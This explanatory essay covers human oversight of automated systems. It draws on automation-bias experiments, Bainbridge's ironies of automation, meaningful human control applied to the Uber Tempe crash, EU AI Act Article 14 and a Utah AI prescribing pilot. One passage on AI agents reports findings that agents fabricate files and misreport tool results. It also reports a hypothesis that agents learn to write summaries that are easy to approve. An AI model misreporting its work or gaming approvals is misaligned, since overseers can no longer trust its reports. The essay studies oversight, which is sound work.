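Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events out of 100, against 84 for students without it. They gained about eleven correct responses on the events where the aid was right and lost about six on the twelve where it failed. If those rates held for a less reliable aid, it would still raise the total score until it failed on roughly one event in five. But this calculation counts all mistakes equally, and deleting a real customer is worse than keeping a duplicate.

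Professional pilots were also vulnerable in a more realistic simulation, Aviation Today reports. They received a false message about an engine fire after being reminded that five other indicators of fire were available, and nearly all of them shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Aviation Today lists several possible reasons. People take mental shortcuts, make less effort when they share a task, feel less responsible for it, and may treat the computer as an authority. Later experiments suggest that people can follow bad advice because they don't check the other information, check it but discount it, or look at it without taking it in. Adding a count of affected records to the retailer's permission prompt would help an operator who has no time to run a query, but might do little for one who looks at the number without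 taking it in.

### More automation, worse recovery

Skitka's experiment compared an automated aid with no aid. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments to examine what happens as automation increases. They ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking of people's results. A correlation of +1 means the measured result rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell with every increase.

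| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it breaks down and a person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness, or knowing what the system is doing and why | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. It was strongest in the six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses an action. In those experiments, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions helps people keep track of a situation. If so, the agent-led cleanup is risky partly because the operator never has to think of a command.

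The −0.90 figure deserves caution because not all six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. The method also uses only the order of the results, not their size, so it cannot show how much worse people performed. In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students.

Of the 11 experiments that measured situation awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found an improvement. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reported that situation awareness tended to rise with automation.

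### Bainbridge's ironies

The experiments lasted hours at most, whereas Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) considers what happens to operators over years. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the system and take over when something goes wrong.

Taking over requires practice. An experienced operator of a chemical plant can move a process to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. These skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator who now watches a screen may have become a novice again. The operator also has to take over when something is wrong and the job is harder than usual.

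Knowledge fades too, and people acquire it mainly by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have this experience. The retailer might have the same problem. An administrator who used to remove duplicates by hand knows that customers who sign up in a shop often have no email address, but a successor who has only approved an agent's commands may never have learned this.

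Even a skilled operator needs to know the current state of the process. Some operators came to the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who responds to a sudden alarm has no chance to do this.

Watching an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention for no more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Plants sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

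Bainbridge's most fundamental objection is that even an alert expert cannot check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better or faster than a person. If the computer weighs more factors than the expert can follow, the expert can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

The paper's remedies include a short period of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. Failures should also be obvious, because a controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide the fault until it is too late to control. The most reliable systems may need the most investment in operator training, since their operators get the least practice.

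### The case against levels

Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. The board argued that they focused designers' attention on the computer rather than on how computer and operator work together. It also observed that a system can be at several levels at once, because its operator may delegate some functions and keep others.

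Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues made a broader criticism in a 2013 article on the "seven deadly myths" of autonomous systems. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, accept their conclusion and summarize some of the reasons: a single ordered scale lacks context, is not centred on people and ignores differences between functions.

The four-function model had already addressed the last complaint, but the first is harder to answer. An agent that deletes records without asking is at the same level whether it works on a disposable copy or on the retailer's only database. A company that reports the level without saying what the agent can reach omits most of what determines the possible damage.

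Defenders of the scale have narrowed their claims. Onnasch and colleagues call one system more automated than another only if it is higher on at least one function or level and lower on none. By this rule, the agent-led cleanup is more automated than the operator-led one. But the rule cannot rank a system that does all the analysis but leaves the action to a person against one that acts by itself on a person's analysis. Wickens (2017) argues in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can answer some doubts about its use in design.

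Jamieson and Skraaning, who call level frameworks "abstractions suffering a crisis of confidence", also dispute the evidence. They argue that researchers cannot deduce how people will perform in complex technological systems from experiments on simpler tasks, because complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. When they tested professional operators in realistic simulators, they found little sign of the lumberjack effect.

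Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulator work was not a fair test. They said it had too little statistical power to detect the effect, had measurement problems and gave too little weight to the operators' own accounts of their experience. Jamieson and Skraaning rejected these criticisms in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their conclusion.

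Neither side has settled how large the effect is among trained professionals. But the retailer's operator has probably never practised on a simulator or rehearsed a failure, and in that respect is closer to Skitka's students than to a professional control-room crew. Researchers still use levels despite the criticism, and have since designed new ones for AI agents.

### From control rooms to AI agents

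Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that people who supervise agents gradually lose the attention, judgement and skill that supervision requires. Their position paper draws its evidence from several kinds of research.

The most direct support comes from a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues of experienced software developers who oversee coding agents. The developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its automatic tests. They grew distant from the code they had to review, which made even simple problems hard to find and fix. They also relied too heavily on the agent when they worked in an unfamiliar programming language.

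Other research on agents concerns the agents' own behaviour. Yin and colleagues found that improving a model's reasoning can make it more likely to make up tools that don't exist or misreport what a tool returned. Another study found that agents conceal failures, for example by fabricating files. These behaviours make oversight harder, but they are not evidence that overseers get worse at it.

Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on research into other technologies for their claim that people's abilities decline. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and others found that chatbot users mistake a fluent style or the presence of citations for accuracy. The people in these studies were asking for text, not supervising a series of actions. The evidence on lost situation awareness comes largely from older automation, and some of the evidence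 on boredom is developers' own accounts of their work.

The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If a company trains an agent on approvals from tired overseers, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve, and the overseers may then pay even less attention. This is plausible wherever companies treat approval as a sign of success, but it remains a hypothesis, and no study the paper cites has observed the whole loop.

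The study of developers documents shortcuts, but people might take these from their first day with an agent. To show that oversight itself causes a decline, researchers would have to test the same people before and after months of supervising agents and compare them with similar people who kept doing the work by hand.

The analogy with control rooms is also imperfect. Bainbridge's operators might have had seconds to stabilize a reactor, and a gauge in Skitka's simulator left the red zone after ten seconds whether or not anyone had responded. The retailer's DELETE command can wait while the operator tries it on a copy of the database and counts the missing records. Nobody can run such a test on an aircraft in flight. The time pressure in many agent products is therefore a choice that a company can reverse. The loss of skill is harder to avoid, because an operator with unlimited time still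 has to know what to look for.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorize, often as part of a long plan. They add that agents are improving faster than researchers can study their effects on people. This is a good reason not to count on adaptation, but it does not show that adaptation will fail.

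Several of their remedies resemble Bainbridge's. Overseers would regularly do the underlying task without AI and sometimes record their own decision before seeing the agent's. Companies could also track whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. The authors admit that this tracking is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to game it. An operator who knows that the company times each review can leave the prompt open without reviewing it.

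They also recommend seeded tests, which plant known errors in an agent's output. Bainbridge warned about a similar idea, saying that if a company artificially increases the number of computer failures to keep operators alert, the operators will stop trusting the system. The retailer could reduce this risk by telling operators after each test which command was planted, so that they do not blame the agent for it.

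## The tracking and tracing test, applied to a driverless car crash

A seeded test examines one person at one screen, but a failure may begin with the engineers who built the system or the managers who deployed it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose a test for the whole arrangement of people and machines. They took the term from the weapons debate, although Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, at one point credit them with introducing it. A system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions:

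- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** the system's behaviour leads back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who is in a position to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Both conditions adapt a 1998 theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people are responsible for their own actions. The theory requires that the process leading to an action be able to respond to strong reasons. That requirement isn't met when a person with agoraphobia sees that someone in the street needs help but is unable to go outside. The process must also be the person's own and not, for example, the product of brainwashing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend these requirements from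 a single mind to the machines people act through.

The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a television viewer sees Federer beat Nadal in the Wimbledon final, unaware that rain has stopped play and the broadcaster is showing last year's match. Federer then wins this year's final too. The viewer correctly believes that Federer is champion, but would have believed it even if Federer had lost, so the belief does not track the result.

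A machine can be right by accident in the same way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly by checking for snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs in its training data showed snow. It would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf. To track the right property, it would have to give correct answers in snow, on grass and in many other settings. Tracking therefore depends on what a system would do in situations that may never have come up.

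Tracing can lead back to an earlier moment. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when the accident happens, but is responsible because they chose to drink knowing they would drive. With a machine, tracing may also lead to another person, such as a designer or a commander.

Neither condition requires a person to operate the system directly. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if planners give it a separate lane that cyclists cannot enter. The operator from the weapons debate who presses a button by reflex does not have such control. Control can also be missing when everyone involved is competent at their own job. In one of the paper's examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Tracing fails because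 nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. The final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a second-by-second record of the software's behaviour.

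The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, about 350 feet ahead. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then alternated between the two before classifying her as a bicycle for about a second. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it predicted either that she would stay still or that she would travel along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had not designed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk.

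The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Avoiding it would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. The engineers had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms and to let the safety driver take over. No warning sounded during the pause. The software then sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because the engineers had ruled out hard braking that would make a crash less severe but not prevent it.

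The car responded to some human reasons and not to others:

| Human reason | What the car did | Tracked? |
|---|---|---|
| Drive at the speed limit | Sped up from 35 to 44 mph when the limit rose | Yes |
| Avoid violent braking after false alarms | Held back emergency braking for one second | Yes |
| Avoid hitting a person who crosses away from a crosswalk | Continued towards her without emergency braking | No |
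| Let the safety driver take over | Gave up control when Vasquez turned the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact | Yes, but too late |

Arizona requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian. That duty applied even if Herzberg was breaking the state's law that pedestrians outside a crosswalk must give way. Uber also trained its safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers, so both the law and the company recognized the reason that the software failed to track. The crosswalk had the same role as the snow in the wolf photographs, because the software's predictions about a person depended partly on the road markings around them.

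Uber later simulated the crash with its September 2018 software. The new version recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The simulation is the right kind of evidence for tracking because it shows how the system responds to a given situation, but it covers only one situation, which the engineers already knew about.

### Who understood the car and answered for it

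Vasquez is a plausible candidate for the person that tracing requires. She had completed Uber's training, which lasted at least three weeks and covered the system's limitations, and had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge as a factor. It found that she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and did not look up for 5 seconds. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

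Read literally, the tracing condition was met, because Vasquez, the backup driver, was in a position to understand both the system and her responsibility for it. The court also held her responsible and sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to do more than identify someone to blame. They want people in the chain who are "capable and motivated" to prevent bad outcomes, and they ask designers to study whether supervisors can do what the design expects of them. According to both the NTSB and the experiments on inattentive supervisors, people are very poor at watching automation for failures.

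Uber had made the task harder in autumn 2017 by cutting the crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. The few checks it made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, so the company had reason to know that its main safeguard was unreliable. It dismissed nine of those drivers and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and she had received a performance reward a few months earlier.

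Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving. It did this because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

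These decisions can be traced to Uber, but the tracing condition requires a person. The division had no dedicated safety manager, and its head of operations was supposed to cover that role. In its findings, the NTSB criticized the organization but did not identify anyone who understood how the missing safeguards combined and accepted responsibility for the result. The tracing condition was therefore met for the duty to watch the road, but there is no evidence that it was met for the design of the whole operation. The engineers relied on the driver to catch what their software missed. The managers also relied on the driver, but they seldom checked whether the driver was paying attention.

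### Four properties for designers

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn the two conditions into four properties that designers can aim for. Designers can measure some parts of these properties, but for other parts they have only a question to answer.

The system should have an explicit "moral operational design domain", which sets out where it can operate and where it ought to. Uber restricted its Tempe tests to mapped routes, speeds of up to 45 mph and weather without heavy rain or snow. An inspector can test whether the software refuses to start on an unmapped road, but no test can settle whether a car that does not expect jaywalkers ought to be driving through a city at night. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that moral boundaries will remain blurred and want people, not the machine, to decide when to depart from them.

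People and machines should also have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. Researchers could measure part of this by asking safety drivers to predict what the car will do in various situations and comparing their answers with what it does. In Tempe, the one-second pause made sense only if the driver was watching the road, and the software did not check whether the driver was. Uber later installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. The designer still has to decide what each side needs to know about the other.

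The property closest to being measurable is that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority to control the system, and their authority should not exceed their ability. Vasquez had full authority, since turning the wheel or pressing the brake would disengage the software at once. Uber could have tested its drivers' ability by staging hazards on a closed track after half an hour of uneventful driving and comparing their response times with the time available on the road. It would still have had to choose an acceptable failure rate.

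Finally, the machine's actions should be explicitly linked to human decisions, so that investigators can work back from an outcome to the decisions behind it. People should also be aware of their moral responsibility when they make those decisions. An auditor could measure the links by picking actions at random and counting how many can be traced to a recorded decision. Awareness is harder to measure, because a signature doesn't show that the signer understood their responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this property may demand more than the original tracing condition. They regard all four properties as necessary but not sufficient, and leave it to each project to find suitable metrics.

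*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) offers nine principles and a map of everyone who influences a system. The machine and its user are at the centre, designers and trainers are further out, and regulators and society are at the edge. Developers first identify the parts of the system, then the people with close control and those with distant influence. Finally, they use prompting questions to examine tracing and tracking. For the Tempe crash, the map would include Arizona's transport department, whose insufficient oversight the NTSB listed as a contributing factor.

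One of Calvert's principles is redundancy, which the original theory lacks. Uber's removal of the second crew member and the Volvo's automatic braking shows why redundancy matters, because a system can meet both of the original conditions without any backup. Calvert's expectation that users become more capable of control with experience is less convincing. The NTSB warns that operators are more likely to become complacent the better an automated system works.

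The framework produces a diagram of control, not a measurement. Calvert does describe an earlier method that gives a numerical score for tracing in automated driving, based on how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. Tracking, which Calvert calls "more difficult to capture", has no matching score. The technical design needed to achieve it is outside the paper's scope.

### Objections and replies

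The definition of tracking requires that the reasons be human but does not specify whose they must be. In Tempe, the software tracked its engineers' wish to avoid false alarms but not a pedestrian's interest in staying alive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that whose reasons count depends on the setting, and that people have to decide this before they design the system. For cars, they choose traffic law and some unwritten conventions of the road over an individual driver's interpretation of the rules.

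They also accept the uncomfortable consequence that if a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack, the weapon is under meaningful human control, because it tracks the commander's reasons and the commander understands it. They regard control as necessary for a good outcome but not sufficient. Their position is consistent, but it means two inspectors who agree on every fact can reach opposite verdicts if they start with different people's reasons. Inspectors therefore need a written list of the relevant reasons before they begin.

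It is also unclear how anyone could observe tracking in a system that learned its behaviour from data. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive, but the relevant situations are unlimited, and engineers may not know which features a learned system relies on. A good record in ordinary use is weak evidence of tracking. Uber's test cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and safety drivers routinely met jaywalkers, but the software did not account for them.

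One reply is to set a threshold, so that a system counts as tracking if it is reliable enough for its purpose. Another is to simplify its surroundings, as with the separate lane for driverless cars, which leaves fewer situations to test. Both make the problem more manageable, but someone still has to choose which situations to sample when judging whether the system meets the threshold.

A deeper objection is that the account explains responsibility better than it explains control. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) says that meaningful human control is meant to avoid situations in which no moral agent is responsible. But people can be responsible because they gave up control, as a drunk driver did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give another example, a person who decides an important matter by tossing a coin. That person must answer for the result but did not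 control it. Chin and colleagues define control as requiring the ability to achieve a goal reliably, which a coin toss does not provide.

The best reply is that the account requires both conditions. A coin toss passes tracing but fails tracking, because the reasons for or against a choice don't affect how the coin lands. This answers the objection in principle, but in practice an organization can document a responsible person much more easily than it can demonstrate tracking, and the documents alone show only who will take the blame.

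### The database agent

The retailer's DELETE command fails in the same way as the wolf classifier. A shared email address usually means that two records belong to one customer, just as snow usually meant a wolf. But the command also treats missing addresses as a match, so it does not track the director's reason for the cleanup, which was to remove repeated records without losing any customers.

Tracing concerns particular people and past decisions, so the retailer can document it. It could log who wrote the task, who restricted the agent's account, what the supplier told them about the agent's limits, and who approved each command. An auditor could then pick a deleted record and trace it back to those decisions. To check that the director understands what they are approving, the auditor could ask them before the run what the agent would do with customers who have no email address.

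The answer might reveal the same gap as the weapon example. The supplier's engineers may know that the agent sometimes mishandles empty fields but expect customers to check its work. The director may accept full responsibility while believing that the agent handles them correctly. The log would be complete, with a name beside every decision, but nobody would meet the tracing condition.

The retailer can sample tracking but cannot document it in this way, because tracking concerns what the agent would do with data it has not yet processed. A tester could make copies of the database and change one fact at a time, so that two relatives share an email address, one customer has two addresses, or an address is missing. If the agent tracks the director's reason, its choice of records to delete should change when the facts about which records are duplicates change, but not when only irrelevant details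 change.

If the agent passes 300 test runs, chosen at random from the kinds of cleanup the retailer expects, the retailer can be about 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than one in a hundred such runs. That figure applies only to the version tested and to the kinds of data in the sample. If every customer in the test data had an email address, the retailer would learn nothing from the runs about what the agent would do to the 4,000 customers who signed up in a shop.

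## Human oversight in the EU AI Act and in Utah's prescribing pilot

No law requires the retailer to run those 300 tests, but lawmakers are stricter about software that affects people's jobs, schooling or liberty. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, classifies systems that rank job applicants as "high-risk", and Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while they are in use. In October 2026, Utah let an AI system prescribe acne treatments, with physicians checking every prescription at first and fewer later.

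The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 applies to the provider, which can build oversight measures into the system, list measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

### What an overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which shows the text as amended in July 2026, lists five things that a high-risk system must enable its overseers to do:

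- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

All five apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider has some room to argue that its system needs less.

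The power to override or reverse an output is weaker than step approval, because the system does not have to wait for anyone. If a program ranks job applicants and a recruiter sends the rejections, the recruiter can ignore the ranking before anyone is harmed, but if an AI agent sends them, the recruiter can only contact applicants after they have been rejected. Article 14 permits either design if the oversight measures are proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy.

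The stop function is activation control, but halting in "a safe state" requires more than a working stop button. Suppose an agent moves applicants' files between two databases by deleting each file from the old one and then adding it to the new one. If the recruiter presses stop between the two steps, the file is lost. A safer design copies the file first and deletes the original only after checking the copy. Engineers could test this design by pressing stop at a thousand random moments and counting the missing files.

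The clause on automation bias is much less demanding. The provider must enable overseers to stay aware of the bias, but the clause doesn't require overseers to resist it. The students in Skitka's experiment knew their automated aid could fail but still followed most of its wrong instructions.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. Reviewing separately stops one person from copying the other, but the same blurred photographs may still mislead both, in which case the second reviewer may catch almost none of the first's mistakes.

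The rule also has a large exception for police, migration, border control and asylum work, where EU or national law can lift it on the grounds that it is disproportionate. A false match in those fields can get someone arrested or deported.

### Overseers and logs

Deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that companies tend to point to an organizational chart and assume that this is enough. A chart can show who has authority, but it is poor evidence that those people have the competence or time to do the job.

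High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, according to INNOQ's plain-language guide *Article 26*. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 requires the log to identify the people who verified each match, but it does not explicitly require this for other high-risk systems. A recruiter's log could therefore include every ranking the system produced without showing whether the recruiter ever disagreed with one.

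The clauses differ in whether they require a control to exist, to be used or to work:

| Duty | What would satisfy it | Presence, exercise or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Build in or specify oversight measures | A measure in the product or its instructions | Presence |
| Enable people to override the system | A usable override, and enough information to use it | Presence |
| Enable people to stop it in a safe state | A stop function that leaves nothing half done | Presence, and effect once someone presses stop |
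| Have two people confirm a biometric match | Two separate confirmations before any action | Exercise |
| Assign competent overseers | Trained people with authority and support | Presence |
| Keep logs | Records of the system's operation | None directly, but they can be evidence of exercise |
| Make the system one that people can oversee "effectively" | The Act gives no measure | Effect |

How much the requirement achieves therefore depends mostly on how regulators interpret the word "effectively". A regulator could read it strictly and demand evidence that overseers catch mistakes, but the Act does not state how many they must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the trade-off for inspectors. Checklists are cheap but may pass oversight that doesn't work, while experiments with real overseers are expensive and have to be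 repeated in each setting. A checklist can confirm that the ranking tool has an override button, whereas an experiment would give recruiters rankings in which some good applicants had been placed last and count how many of those mistakes the recruiters corrected.

### When the duties apply, and to which agents

Providers and deployers do not yet have to meet these duties. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that a package of amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI embedded in products already covered by EU safety law.

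For systems already in use on the relevant date, the Act generally applies to operators only if the design later changes significantly, according to EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Companies that sell agents often replace the underlying model every few months, so whether the Act applies to existing agents will depend largely on whether regulators count a new model as a significant change.

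The duties apply to a general-purpose agent only when it is put to a high-risk use. The Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. It covers matters such as documentation and, for the most capable models, the assessment of systemic risks, but has no equivalent of Article 14. The agent that cleans the retailer's customer database is not high-risk, even if it deletes many customer records.

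If the retailer uses the same agent to rank applicants for shop work, it could itself become the provider, because Article 25 can make a provider of a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. The retailer would then have to ensure effective oversight of a system whose model and harness it did not build.

The Act exempts systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, unless they profile people. Its preamble gives detecting duplicates among a large number of applications as one example. An agent that did this might therefore fall outside Article 14, even if it treated all applicants without an email address as one person.

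### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules of this kind can do harm. Green examined 41 policies and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that officials be free to depart from the machine's advice, and some require the human contribution to be "meaningful". All three approaches rely on people being able to spot an algorithm's mistakes. Green reviewed the experimental evidence and concluded that people mostly cannot, and that explanations of the algorithm's reasoning don't reliably help.

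If Green is right, an oversight rule can be worse than no rule. Suppose a welfare agency wants an algorithm to flag fraud, and critics object that it makes too many mistakes. The agency promises that an official will review each flag. This overcomes the political opposition, and the agency buys the algorithm. The official then approves most of the wrong flags, and when one of them causes a scandal, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. Without the promise, the agency might have had to fix the algorithm or not use it.

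Green would place the burden on the institution instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and could reject the proposal. Public bodies covered by the AI Act will have to do something similar when they assess the effect on fundamental rights, since they must describe how they will carry out human oversight. But this description does not show that the oversight works, and the Act does not require the public's approval.

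Later evidence supports the first half of Green's argument. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), by Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre, reports an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The AI Act classes both uses of AI as high-risk. The participants followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one. However, they did not have the training that the Act will require of overseers, so the result is better evidence about untrained reviewers than about whether Article 14 will work.

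In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price offer a partial reply, pointing out that the law puts people into automated decisions for many reasons besides catching errors. A person may be there to slow a process down, to take responsibility, or to let someone affected deal with a human being. They argue that lawmakers should decide which role they want and equip the person for it. On this view, an official who catches few errors may still be useful. But an agency that defended its algorithm by promising that somebody would catch the errors can't rely on this reply.

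Green's remedy is also easier to apply to governments than to private companies, which have no electorate. Utah's approach falls between the two, since a company proposes the oversight and a state office has to agree to it.

### Three stages of review in Utah

On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues initial prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. An adult in Utah answers a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone. Within about 15 minutes the system produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can choose only from preapproved treatments. The system cannot prescribe oral medicines or treat severe acne.

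Those limits are goal-setting control, and they apply throughout. The physicians' part changes from stage to stage:

| Stage | Physicians' review | Degree of control over a prescription |
|---|---|---|
| The first 100 patients | Every prescription, before the patient receives it | Step approval |
| Up to the 500th patient | Every prescription, after the system has issued it | Goal-setting control, with correction afterwards |
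| Later patients | A weekly sample, after the system has issued the prescriptions | Goal-setting control, with correction of sampled cases |

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, Utah's system moves from level 5, where it needs approval to act, to level 7, where it acts and always reports. In the last stage it is closer to level 8, because physicians see most prescriptions only if they look for them.

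Published accounts of the stages differ. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, reports that two physicians independently approve each early prescription. It describes a review "at least weekly" in the second stage and, in the third, a monthly check of 10 percent of prescriptions plus every case involving a side effect or an escalation. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. It is also unclear whether the second stage ends at the 500th patient or, as a company adviser told KSL for *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, covers about 500 more.

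A patient prescribed an unsuitable cream might use it for a day before a physician steps in if review is daily, or for a week if review is weekly. That risk is tolerable for most acne creams, which is a good reason to start with acne. The delay would be much harder to defend for a drug that can cause serious harm in a single dose.

The state mostly sets conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain state rules for twelve months, makes the company responsible for monitoring, and stresses that the state does not endorse the technology. It also forbids the company from disclaiming liability for physical or medical harm in its terms of service. This answers part of Green's complaint, because the company can't use its terms to shift the risk to patients, although it could still try to blame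 a reviewing physician.

The agreement cannot override federal law. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot leaves open whether the software is a medical device that needs federal clearance and whether an AI system may lawfully prescribe.

### What a sample can reveal

In the last stage, the physicians' knowledge of the system depends on arithmetic. Suppose 1 percent of prescriptions are wrong and a physician checks a random sample of 100. Each prescription has a 99 percent chance of being right, so the chance that the sample contains at least one error is

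1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63 percent. In more than a third of such samples, a perfect reviewer would find nothing wrong.

A clean sample of 100 prescriptions is therefore weak reassurance. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 shows that an error rate of about 3 percent would still produce a clean sample 5 percent of the time. The rule of three approximates this rate by dividing three by the sample size. To rule out an error rate of 1 percent with the same confidence, the physician would need about 300 prescriptions without an error, the same number as the retailer's test runs.

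These figures assume that the physician recognizes every error. A tired or overly trusting physician may miss some, which makes the system look safer than it is. If the physician notices only half of the errors, the chance of finding one in the sample falls from 63 to 39 percent, and a sample in which the physician finds no errors is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6 percent.

If a reliable reviewer checks 100 prescriptions a week and finds no errors for four weeks, the combined samples lower the upper limit on the error rate to about 0.75 percent. As with the retailer's tests, this holds only if the system and the mix of patients stay the same.

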